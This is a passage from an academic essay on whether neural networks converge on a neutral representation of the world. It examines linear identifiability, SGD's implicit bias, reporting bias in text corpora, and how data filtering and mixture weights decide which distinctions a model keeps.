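If future experiments find much closer agreement, this would support neutrality only to the extent that agreement is more likely under a neutral endpoint than under the alternatives. Suppose we start with even odds between a neutral endpoint and a shared selection, and think agreement is 90% likely given a neutral endpoint and 80% likely given a shared selection. Observing agreement then raises the probability of a neutral endpoint from 50% to only 53%.

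In an extreme case from the three-bit world, four laboratories have models with room for only 2 bits, which must keep either shape and position or match and position. Two laboratories also record the object's texture, and the other two record texture and both bells. By the losses worked out earlier, the models trained without bells should keep shape and those trained with bells should keep match. If each model places its four groups at the corners of a square, CKA is 1 between models from laboratories that record the same things and 1/2 between the others. Someone who compared only the models trained without bells would find perfect agreement and might conclude that shape is fundamental to the world.

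Real models have many such common causes. They learn from overlapping parts of the internet, which Koepke and colleagues consider enough to explain the agreement about broad categories. Most use similar architectures and objectives. People also took the photographs and wrote the texts that the models learn from, usually choosing subjects that interest people.

Differences in how much models agree do not show which of these explanations is right. Agreement is highest among copies of one language model trained with different seeds, which share their data, objective and architecture. It is lower among vision models, which have less in common, and lowest between vision and language models, which have the least in common. We would expect this order if shared training conditions produce agreement. A defender of neutrality would expect it too, because models trained on the same kind of data also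 receive more of the same information about the world.

Experiments that change one factor at a time are more informative. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that identified overlap in training data and tasks as causes of similarity between models. This finding challenges the claim that capable models converge whatever their training, though a defender could say that overlap only speeds up a convergence that would happen anyway.

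In a preprint from late 2024, Ciernik and colleagues examined whether similarities between vision models carry over from one set of test images to another. The training objective mattered most. Self-supervised models that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be so on others, but this was less true of models trained to classify images or to match them with text. This partly helps the defender, because training without labels seems to produce relationships between models that depend less on the choice of test images. However, two models can also be consistently different, and the result implies that how far agreement extends depends partly on the objective.

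Shi and colleagues trained networks on a single source of images with two different contrastive objectives. They prove that, in an idealised version of this experiment, the two learners come to agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. Computed solutions for the idealised version behaved as predicted, although it took about 17 billion training examples for nearly all pairs to agree exactly on the order of distances among eight inputs. Among actual networks trained on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs with different objectives failed the researchers' test of agreement, even for neighbours. Sharing data was therefore not enough to make these small networks agree, though the result may not hold at scale.

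Ordinary engineering practices can also make models agree. In the same work, Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to reconstruct their inputs. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size agreed on distances or neighbours closely enough to pass the test. With weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, the runs agreed reliably once there were enough data. If every laboratory used weight decay, their networks would agree on distances that the reconstruction task does not determine.

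### What an aligned representation is about

Landau and Keren argued in 2026 that alignment between representations does not settle what they are about. For example, the twelve hours on a clock face form a circle, and so do the twelve notes of the chromatic scale if we treat notes an octave apart as the same. Suppose one network represents the hours as equally spaced points on a circle, and another represents the notes in the same way. If we pair midnight with C, one o'clock with C sharp and so on, CKA and the neighbour score are both 1, even though one network represents times of day and the other represents pitches.

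We chose the pairing in this example, and the dataset supplies it in the experiments with pictures and captions. The pairing makes it plausible that the vectors for a photograph of a dog and its caption are both about the dog, but they could also both be about what people tend to photograph and write about together. A high score is compatible with either interpretation, because it measures only how well the relations among the items match.

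A realist could answer that a representation is about whatever normally causes it. The vision model's vector for a dog would then be about dogs, because light reflected from dogs normally produces it. This may be correct, but it means that causal history determines what the representation is about, and the alignment plays no part.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Trained models might agree because their data come from the same world or because the data were selected in the same way. Separating these explanations requires varying the world and the selection independently, which is difficult with internet data but possible in a simulation. Researchers could build two worlds with the same kinds of objects but different regularities, and use two rules to decide which events to record in each. Both rules would record every kind of event, but in different proportions, so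 that neither group of models lacks information that the other has. The researchers would then train many networks on these records and compare their representations on the same test items.

| Compared with each other | Same recording rule | Different recording rules |
|---|---|---|
| Same world | Upper limit on agreement | High if the shared world explains agreement, lower if the shared selection does |
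| Different worlds | Lower if the shared world explains agreement, high if the shared selection does | Lower limit on agreement |

The comparison should use layers chosen in advance, several neighbourhood sizes and more than one set of test items, with untrained networks as a further baseline. It should also repeat the design with different training objectives, since sharing one objective could make the models agree in every cell.

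The most informative result would be how the top right cell changes with scale. If a shared world is the main cause of agreement, the gap in agreement between networks with different recording rules and networks with the same one should shrink towards zero as capacity and data grow, including for close neighbours. If selection is the main cause, the gap should settle at a positive value, as it does for the idealised learners trained on field guides and household captions. Even a gap of zero would show only that the gap closes for the range of recording rules tested, so those rules should differ at least as much as the interests of the people who might use the models.

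## Equal predictions with different internal organisation

The experiment would compare the internal organisation of networks. The training loss depends only on the probabilities a network assigns to its outputs, and it affects internal organisation only through them. Simplicity and emphasis are properties of that organisation, namely which distinctions a network keeps and how far apart it places the things it distinguishes. Broad prediction can determine these properties only to the extent that equal predictions require equal organisation.

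### Last layers that agree up to a linear map

In the last layer, equal predictions require a good deal. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study networks that compute probabilities in the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the vector for the input, g(y) is a vector for the output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. This covers BERT, some contrastive learners and language models such as GPT-2, where x is the text so far, y is the next token and f(x) is the vector in the last layer.

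Suppose two such networks give the same probability to every output for every input. For any two outputs a and b, dividing one probability by the other removes the sum, and taking logs leaves

f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)).

Each pair of outputs therefore gives one linear equation. If the vectors have M dimensions, M pairs with linearly independent differences are enough to solve for f(x). The solution is f(x) = A f′(x), where the invertible matrix A is the same for every input. Roeder and colleagues call this property linear identifiability.

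The proof requires at least M + 1 sufficiently varied outputs, where M is the number of dimensions in the model's vectors. The smallest GPT-2 has 768-dimensional vectors and about 50,000 tokens, so it easily meets this condition. A yes-or-no classifier with 768 dimensions does not, because its outputs constrain one direction and leave the other 767 free.

The same equations show that the last layer gives two texts the same vector exactly when they have the same next-token probabilities. This makes the last layer a minimal sufficient representation, with the next token as the target. So for an ideal predictor of this form, the target determines which distinctions the last layer keeps.

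The theorem assumes identical predictions, which trained networks don't make. Roeder and colleagues therefore compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were closer to linear maps of each other than three earlier layers were. Among small contrastive image networks, this similarity increased with data and network size.

But a linear map can change how strongly a representation emphasises each feature without changing its predictions. Suppose a network represents shape and colour by two numbers, each +1 or −1. If we multiply the shape number by 3 in every input vector and divide it by 3 in every output vector, the inner products between input and output vectors stay the same, and so do the predictions. But in the input vectors, shape's share of the variance rises from 50% to 90%. The red circle was equally far from the blue circle and the red square,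 and is now three times as far from the red square as from the blue circle. CKA between the two versions is 0.78.

A language model computes the vector for a text separately from the vectors for the possible next tokens, so it can compensate for a stretch in one with a change in the other. The contrastive learner in the derivation by Huh and colleagues can't do this, because the same function supplies both vectors in each inner product. Its predictions therefore fix the whole kernel.

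Roeder and colleagues also warn that reproducible representations may not be impartial, because the choice of task, data, architecture and objective can bias all the representations in the same way.

### A proof of perfect agreement

The stretched and unstretched versions make the same predictions, so something else must determine which one a network learns. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows that in one simple kind of network, the training algorithm determines this.

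The theorem applies to deep linear networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Fixed matrices before and after these layers represent the rest of a larger network. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise, and the loss is the squared error. Two networks can have different depths and widths, and can receive their inputs in different forms, as long as an invertible matrix turns one form into the other. Under these conditions, every layer of one network has the same kernel as every layer of the other, up to an overall scale.

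This is surprising because most of the solutions with the lowest loss don't agree in this way. As in the example with shape and colour, any layer can stretch its output without changing the loss if the next layer reverses the stretch. This is called a symmetry of the loss. But stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of data, behaves to a good approximation as if it also penalised the average squared size of the gradient. In a two-layer network that predicts shape and colour, stretching shape by 3 in the first layer and undoing this in the second makes this penalty about 2.8 times as large, so SGD favours the unstretched version.

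The networks' agreement comes from the symmetry of the loss together with SGD's bias towards some of the equally good solutions. Huh and colleagues expected agreement to come from many tasks, greater capacity or a preference for simple functions, but none of these plays a part here. The networks have only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function with the same capacity.

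The same reasoning shows what this emphasis depends on. Suppose that, for the same two-layer network, a laboratory records shape on a scale three times as large, either in the inputs or in the labels (including their noise). The table gives shape's share of the variance in the hidden layer when the solution is selected by SGD and when it is selected by weight decay, the penalty on large parameters.

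| Change to the recording | Solution favoured by SGD | Solution favoured by weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Shape three times as large in the inputs | 50% | 75% |
| Shape three times as large in the labels | 90% | 75% |

Under SGD, the scale of the inputs makes no difference, which is good news for a defender of neutrality. A network that receives lengths in feet would arrive at the same representation as one that receives them in metres. But the scale of the labels changes the emphasis a great deal, and labels are where people state what a network should predict. Training without human labels doesn't avoid this. A network that reconstructs its own inputs uses them as labels too, so the scale on which somebody recorded them matters after all. (Language models predict tokens, which have no scale, so for them this is only an analogy.)

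Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody has yet confirmed the effect of labels in an experiment. They also say the agreement fails if each network receives relevant information that the other lacks or if the prediction errors depend on the input. It fails too if the weights change continuously instead of in steps, because the result then depends on their initial values. Weight decay also breaks it, although Shi and colleagues found that weight decay made linear networks agree. The two findings are compatible because weight decay can select a single solution for each form of the input, with the solution differing between forms.

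### When predictions are almost equal

Real networks only come close to the best predictions, and close predictions guarantee much less about internal organisation than equal ones. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two networks of the form covered by linear identifiability can make arbitrarily similar predictions and still have last layers that no linear map relates. They measure the difference in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log-loss from using one network's probabilities when the other's are correct.

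Suppose one network gives a photograph a 99% chance of showing a cat, 0.9% a dog and 0.1% a spaceship, and another swaps the figures for the dog and the spaceship. The divergence between their predictions is only 0.025 bits. If both are 99.99% sure of the cat and split the remainder in the same proportions, the divergence falls to 0.00025 bits. But the proof of linear identifiability relies on the ratios between probabilities, even when the probabilities are very small. The ratio of dog to spaceship is still nine to one in one network and one to nine in the other, so the vectors can differ as much as before.

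Nielsen and colleagues construct such pairs of networks by rearranging which labels' vectors are neighbours and moving each input's vector along with that of its correct label. They then lengthen the label vectors, which makes both networks more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence between the two networks' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation is 1 when a linear map turns one network's vectors into the other's and 0 when the two sets are uncorrelated. It never exceeded 0.001 over the same range of lengths.

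A milder version appeared in networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. After one training run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and after another they lay between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the two networks were equally successful but their predictions were not nearly equal, with a divergence of about 1.1. Their last layer also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room to arrange ten categories.

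Nielsen and colleagues also define another distance between predictions, which takes into account the log-probabilities of unlikely outputs. They prove that networks close by this measure must have similar representations. In a simple artificial task, wider networks were closer and had more similar representations. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the distance was too large for the theorem to guarantee any similarity.

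Predicting language seems to test more of these ratios than sorting photographs does, because a word that is almost impossible in one context is plausible in another, and a large enough collection of text includes many such contexts. This may partly explain why similarity rises with more data. But the weight log-loss gives each ratio depends on how often its outputs occur, so training puts the weakest constraints on the relations that matter least to the training distribution.

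### The same picture from different machinery

Linear identifiability also covers only the last layer's representation, which earlier layers can compute in very different ways. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give an example with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as input, and outputs the pixel's colour. One can therefore draw every neuron's activity as a picture too, and see how the network builds up its result.

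One of the networks, which draws a skull, comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents from 15 candidates at a time while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks. The researchers rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used SGD to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to draw the same skull, which it did almost perfectly.

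The two networks are very different internally. The evolved network builds the skull from only 24 distinct patterns, which are symmetric from early on, and has separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has many more patterns, and none of its 12 hidden layers represents the two sides of the skull as mirror images. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it computes one regularity in several pieces, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent affect each other.

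The researchers tested the objection that the trained network might have tidy features that are visible only after rotating its vectors. They looked at the main directions of variation and changed weights along random directions, and found the same disorder. A more serious objection is that nothing in the network's training required tidy features. It was trained on every pixel of its one picture, so it never had to apply the symmetry to anything new. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of using SGD might cause much less fracturing, and that other training methods can also cause it.

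It is harder to tell whether large language models are fractured. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers all three times it was asked, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used different procedures for the two, though it could also have used a single unreliable procedure that the animal names disrupted. Kumar and colleagues expect larger models to stop making such errors, but point out that this wouldn't prove the fractures were gone.

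The skull shows that a network can produce a perfect output without the most economical organisation. It is less convincing as an example of a neutral organisation that SGD missed, because the evolved network came from a long series of choices by people who kept the variants they found interesting. It isn't surprising, then, that its weights control things people care about, such as the mouth.

### Features that a network computes equally well

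A network can also compute two features equally well but represent one much more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent features of strings of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new examples. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one only about 5%.

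The network used the hard feature to produce its answers. When the researchers moved the vectors along that feature's direction, the network changed its answer about the hard feature but not about the easy one. This took a smaller shift than changing its answer about the easy feature.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since training the networks on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another part arises because a hard feature can have several good representations. In the three-bit world, one network might use a unit for red circles and a unit for blue squares to detect whether shape and colour match. Another might use a unit for blue circles and a unit for red squares, and both can answer perfectly. But the first network's units separate the two kinds of match and merge the two kinds of mismatch, while the second's do the reverse. CKA between them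 is 0.2, below the average of 0.6 for pairing the four kinds of object at random. Neither representation is minimal, because each keeps 1.5 bits when 1 bit would be enough.

When two equally difficult features appeared in half and a tenth of the examples, the rarer one also took up less variance, although the networks computed both perfectly. In transformers, features that the network had to output earlier, or that had more possible values, were often represented more strongly. These effects are not uniform. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour even though colour was easier to learn, and one combination of training techniques slightly favoured the hard feature.

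This complicates the evidence that trained models learn similar representations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on only the easy feature and very different from one trained on only the hard feature. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier ones. Measured convergence might therefore mostly reflect the easiest features. But the researchers also allow a more optimistic explanation, that learning and efficient computation limit the forms representations can take. They use homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted data without decrypting it, to show that a system can in principle work with features that no simple analysis would find. Such computation is too slow for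 most purposes, which suggests that practical pressures push networks towards simpler representations.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a model in which each object has a small set of attributes that is the same for every network. A network's vector for the object is a weighted sum of directions for those attributes, plus noise. The weights and directions can depend on the training data, objective and architecture. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, objects with many attributes in common are close together in every network, while longer distances can differ between networks. This would explain why networks agree more about neighbours than about whole kernels.

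Support for the model comes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. These features often agreed more between vision and language models than the original vectors did. This may be the most defensible form of convergence, but it doesn't provide a neutral ranking of distinctions, because on this model how much each attribute counts varies from one network to another. Sparse autoencoders also learn by reconstructing the vectors, so a feature that accounts for 5% of the variance affects the loss much less than one that accounts for 50%. The shared list may therefore favour the strong features too.

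### Predicting orbits without a law of force

Differences in organisation matter most when a network has to do something new. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, a 2025 preprint, describes the general problem that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed so far but imply different outcomes if someone intervened.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planetary motion. They trained a transformer to predict orbits very accurately, then trained it a little further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on the planet at each point. If the network had organised its predictions around Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to extend the forces correctly. But when the researchers searched for a formula that described its answers, they found a nonsensical force law.

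*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens, and that the cause remained unclear. It looks for an explanation in the transformer's inductive biases, meaning its tendencies to extend the data in some ways rather than others.

The cause is probably not a lack of information. For a planet that orbits a single sun, its past positions determine its acceleration, so a network that predicts the orbit well has nearly everything it needs to work out the force per unit of mass. But a few examples may not be enough to teach the network to compute the force from that information. Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by gravity. Ellipses are enough to predict undisturbed orbits, but Newton's law is much more useful when a rocket engine changes the orbit.

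The test asked about forces, so it may have favoured the researchers' own vocabulary. A network that had organised itself around ellipses might have done better on a question about ellipses. If the best organisation depends on whether the next question concerns ellipses or forces, then predicting orbits accurately has not removed the dependence on a task.

### Which kind of sameness neutrality needs

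The view that predicting everything removes task-relativity is fairly strong if two representations count as the same whenever they keep the same distinctions. Ideal predictors with the same target and enough varied outputs keep the same distinctions in the last layer. But this result assumes a shared target, so it can't show that the target was neutral.

The defender also wants a ranking of distinctions for when a network has too little room or too few examples to treat them all alike. If an engineer compresses the stretched version of the shape-and-colour network to one number by keeping the direction with the most variance, that number will encode shape. In the unstretched version, shape and colour have equal variance, so this rule doesn't favour either. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that uneven representations can bias what a network learns later. So neutrality requires networks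 to have the same kernel, at least up to an overall scale, and to have it for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's choices.

Linear identifiability doesn't provide a common kernel, because it allows representations to differ by any stretch. The theorem on deep linear networks does provide one, but the scale of the labels determines which distinctions that kernel emphasises. The results on skulls and orbits are less direct evidence about kernels, but they count against inferring from a network's accuracy that it has found the simplest description of its subject. The experiment on rare features is perhaps the most relevant. The networks computed the rare feature without error but still gave it less weight, and it was rare only because of how somebody had assembled the dataset.

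## How the training data decides which distinctions are kept

A theorem by Dalla Riva helps clarify when the frequencies in a training dataset matter. It identifies the distinctions a language model needs to predict the next token as well as possible, and it provides both good support for neutrality and a serious objection to it.

### Which distinctions lower the loss

The theorem starts with a finite set of world states, each with some probability. In each state, every context (the text so far) has its own distribution over next tokens. After "The object's colour is", for example, the next token is "red" in half of the three-bit world's states and "blue" in the other half. Each context counts as a task, weighted by how often it occurs in training. An encoding gives each state a code, which several states may share.

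A predictor that knows only the context and the code does best by averaging the forecasts for all the states with that code, weighted by their probabilities. Dalla Riva proves that its log-loss is then

H(Y|C,W) + Σ P(c) Σ P(z) JS_z(c),

where Y is the next token, C the context and W the world state, and the sums run over contexts c and codes z. The first term is the irreducible entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the exact state. The rest is the excess loss. JS_z(c), the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average extra log-loss in context c from using the averaged forecast instead of the right one for each state. If two equally likely states share a code and always lead to different tokens, it is 1 bit. If all the states with the code have the same next-token distribution, it is zero.

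No part of the excess can be negative, so the excess is zero only if every part is zero. Merged states must therefore give the same next-token distribution in every training context, except for contexts whose total frequency is zero. The simplest encoding with no excess merges all the states that meet this condition and no others. This is the merging recipe from the start, with the next tokens in all the training contexts as the target. Two models that reach zero excess with the simplest encoding on the same training distribution therefore merge the same states, but the theorem doesn't determine how far apart they place the states they keep separate.

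With unlimited capacity, the distinctions that the best predictor keeps depend on which contexts occur in the corpus, not on how often they occur, which favours neutrality. Two states stay distinct at the optimum if even one context with a non-zero frequency gives them different next tokens. A corpus in which 98% of the questions concern shape therefore has the same simplest optimum as one that divides its questions evenly among shape, colour and position. A corpus of questions about shape, match and position also has this optimum, because it too requires all eight states to stay distinct. Adding new contexts to a corpus can split groups of states but never makes it optimal to merge states that the old contexts distinguished.

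If no training context distinguishes two states, a model can merge them without increasing its training loss, even if people could easily describe the difference in words. Another model may keep them apart, so two models with the same training loss can make different predictions in a new context. If a model has merged two states, a better prompt can't separate them, because while the weights stay fixed, a prompt can only bring out distinctions the network already makes.

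### Questions with different frequencies

We can see both sides of the theorem by turning the three-bit world into a corpus of questions. Each context asks about one property of the object, and the next token is the correct answer.

| Questions about shape, colour and position | Room for the code | What the simplest best code drops | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 3 bits | nothing | 0 bits |
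| 98%, 1%, 1% | 3 bits | nothing | 0 bits |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 2 bits | position | 0.2 bits |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 2 bits | shape | 0.2 bits |
| 60%, 40%, 0% | 3 bits | position | 0 bits |

A 2-bit code leaves at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the object, and the average loss is lowest when that uncertainty is about the property that comes up least often in the corpus's questions. When 20% of the questions are about position, leaving position out of the code adds 1 bit of loss on those questions, or 0.2 bits on average. If the frequencies of shape and position are swapped, the same code adds 0.5 bits on average, so it is better to leave out shape, even though the object and the set of possible questions are the same. In the last row, by contrast, the code has enough room to keep position, but position never helps answer a question.

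A limit on memory is one way to model pressure for simplicity. Dalla Riva models it as a price β on each bit of the code. Splitting a group of states is then worthwhile only if the resulting fall in log-loss is more than β times the entropy that the split adds. With the frequencies in the first row, the best code drops position once the price exceeds 0.2, colour once it exceeds 0.3 and shape once it exceeds 0.5. The distinctions with the lowest gain go first. (Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training minimises exactly this combination of loss and price.)

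The gain from a distinction also depends on how reliably the text reflects it. Suppose half of the questions still concern shape, but only three quarters of their answers in the text are correct. Knowing the shape then reduces the log-loss on those questions from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, an average gain of only 0.09 bits per question over the whole corpus. A 2-bit code should now drop shape and keep position, even though more than twice as many questions concern shape. A code can therefore lose a distinction because the text is often wrong about it, just as it can when the text never mentions it.

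How often each kind of question appears in the corpus affects learning as well as memory. Dalla Riva shows how many training examples are enough, under some idealised assumptions, to find an encoding without excess loss. This number grows with the inverse square of the smallest excess loss that a wrong merger would cause. If questions about position fell from 20% of the corpus to 2%, the number would be about a hundred times as large. Actual networks may need far fewer examples, but position would still be the last distinction the guarantee covers as examples are added.

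### Tests on small transformers

Dalla Riva tested these ideas on very small transformers, with languages as the world states. The texts included translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. Networks trained on English, French and German had a higher loss on Italian and Finnish, and higher still on the Voynich manuscript, which is in an undeciphered script. Disagreement between networks about the next token increased in the same order.

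The higher loss is weak evidence for the theorem, since almost any theory of learning predicts that a network will do badly in a language it has never seen. Some of the extra loss could also be irreducible entropy, because some texts are harder to predict than others. The disagreement is more informative because it fits the claim that training does not determine a network's predictions in contexts outside the training data.

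Another test used exact calculations on the texts instead of trained networks. As the penalty on complexity rose, the best encoding merged more languages. The rule about low-gain distinctions predicted every merger for the *Commedia* and all but one step for the *Manifesto*. At that step, the best overall choice differed from the best single merger.

The recovery experiments used code in Lisp, a language full of brackets. In one, networks first learned to predict code without being told whether its brackets balanced. Dalla Riva then mixed in a second set of tasks, which used the same kind of code followed by a token that gave the answer. The loss on that token fell from 25.6 when no training examples included it to 0.19 when all of them did. This shows that a second set of tasks can restore a missing distinction, but the training examples contained the answers to the test.

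The other version avoided this problem. Its networks predicted only code, and the experiment varied how much of that code still had its brackets. The test measured whether the networks predicted code with balanced brackets better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002 when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did. A small share of relevant text therefore produced more than half of the full effect, as a defender would hope.

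Dalla Riva also simulated a population in which networks that did better on this test were more likely to pass on their training recipe. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Developers may be gradually changing their training data in a similar way when they keep the recipes that score well on a benchmark.

These experiments are far from the scale of commercial models, and Dalla Riva presents them as laboratory tests of the theory. In a large model, nobody can list all the contexts and world states, so researchers can test the predictions only indirectly. The theorem also describes the best possible predictor and doesn't show that ordinary training reaches it.

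### What people leave out

The theorem assumes that a context is equally frequent in every state of the world. Real text breaks this assumption because what people mention depends on what they see. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. If one banana in five is green, writers must mention the colour of a green banana about 17 times as often as that of a yellow one. A model that reproduces these frequencies predicts the books correctly but gives the wrong probabilities for the colours of real bananas.

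Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In roughly a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "blinked" 390,692 times. They also found more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crashed about 1,200 times as often as planes in the United States in 2006.

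Part of Gordon and Van Durme's explanation is that people leave out what their readers already know. For example, people don't usually write "the man with two legs". Even a neutral observer might do this, to save words on things that are easy to predict. But Gordon and Van Durme also propose that people write more about what they value, even when it is unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire usually mention the homes destroyed and the people injured, but few readers want to know how many chipmunks died.

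This second tendency is a bigger problem for neutrality, because the frequencies reflect a ranking of importance before anyone assembles a corpus. A model trained on fire reports sees many contexts that depend on what happened to the houses and very few that depend on the chipmunks. If it has too little room for both, the loss favours keeping information about the houses, even if the engineers who trained it had no opinion about which matters more.

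Paik and colleagues measured the effect on knowledge of colour. They asked people how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with books and with language models. In the books, a colour word came before 5.6% of the mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and before 20.3% of the mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as cars. The models' answers matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgements. For objects with one typical colour, the best of these models named that colour 42.9% of the time, slightly less than the 43.9% from counting phrases in the books. Models that had also learned from pictures still showed the bias, but less of it.

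### Filters and quality scores

Developers then select from what people have written. A common method, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), is to train a small classifier to distinguish a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or books, from unfiltered web pages, then keep the pages that look most like the reference. The survey adds that "high-quality" has no precise definition in this field. *AboutMe* (2024) describes other filters that apply simple rules, or score a page by how well a small model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page's text. It also notes that developers sometimes describe their filtering too vaguely for anyone to repeat it.

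*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that filtering for quality "necessarily implies a value judgment". It studies the filter behind GPT-3 using articles from American high school newspapers and demographic data about the schools' areas. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, summarises the finding as a possible bias towards writing more typical of wealthier or more educated groups. It adds that what the filters rate as high quality doesn't match other standards, such as truthfulness or winning a Pulitzer prize.

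A defender could reply that most of what filters remove is useless for any purpose. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) partly supports this, finding that classifier filters work because they discard poor text, not because the remaining text resembles the reference collection. Where the discarded pages are gibberish, removing them is as close to neutral as a selection can be. But one of the classifiers also rated short texts as better for no good reason, and the best share of the data to keep depended on the available computing power, so the same page can be worth keeping for one training run and not for another.

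Filtering can also remove most of the text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests filters on FineWeb2, a multilingual collection of web text, at retention rates as low as 10%. For Arabic, this left so little that the researchers repeated the text ten times. They compared filters by training billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens and ranking the models on benchmarks. People design benchmarks to measure abilities they care about, so those abilities influence which pages count as good.

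In the corpus of questions, a filter this severe can change which property the best code leaves out. Suppose 20% of the questions in the raw text are about shape, 30% about colour and 50% about position. A filter keeps 25% of the shape questions, 10% of the colour questions and 4% of the position questions. It keeps a tenth of the text overall, and the frequencies become 50%, 30% and 20%. The best 2-bit code leaves out shape for the raw text and position for the filtered text. With 3 bits, the filter would not change the best code, because it didn't remove any type of question completely.

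### Mixing the sources

Developers also decide how much to take from each source. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) writes the resulting training distribution as

p(x) = Σ w_k p(x|D_k),

where D_k is a source, or domain, such as web pages or code, and the weights w_k add up to one. The aim is to find the weights that produce a model with good results on a chosen target distribution. Here the target is explicit, even though the model trained on the mixture only has to predict the next token. The same kind of weights decided whether "wolf" or "sofa" was closer to "dog" in the mixture of field guides and household captions.

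DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets the weights by minimising the excess loss in the domain where it is largest, so nobody has to decide whether code matters more than poetry. The data must still be divided into domains, and the three-bit world shows that this choice can change the result.

Suppose questions about shape, colour and position have frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a code must sort the eight states into four pairs. If shape is one domain and colour and position together are another, position makes up 40% of the second domain. Dropping it causes an excess of 0.4 bits there, which is the lowest worst-case excess possible. If shape and colour instead form one domain and position is the other, dropping position causes an excess of one bit in its domain, whereas dropping colour causes an excess of only 0.375 bits in the first. Minimising the worst-case excess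 now means keeping position and dropping colour.

The mix of training data measurably affects what a model can do. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on two kinds of data in ratios of 7:1, 3:1 and 1:1. Changing the ratio improved performance on either MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but worsened it on the other. Both scores improved when the researchers kept the ratio fixed and counted errors on the second kind of data twice as heavily.

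In the theorem, seeing a kind of data twice as often has the same effect on the best encoding as doubling its share of the loss, but in an actual training run the two can lead to different models. Developers therefore have at least two separate ways to decide how much each source matters. They can also change this through the form of the loss and the number of tokens in each text.

### Whether larger and more varied corpora solve the problem

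A defender can accept all this but consider the problem temporary. A small corpus omits many distinctions, and a small model can't represent all the rest. As corpora grow larger and more varied, they should include contexts for nearly all distinctions, and larger models should have the capacity to represent them.

Text also implies facts that people don't state directly. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and that "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep every day. A model that predicts such sentences well could learn facts that almost nobody writes down.

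The best evidence for this reply comes from *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the colour test with much larger models. The table gives the results for objects with one typical colour, with five examples in the prompt.

| Source of the answer | Typical colour correct |
|---|---|
| Counting phrases in books | 43.9% |
| GPT-3, about 0.35 billion parameters | 19.7% |
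| GPT-3, about 175 billion parameters | 82.3% |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 53.0% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 80.8% |

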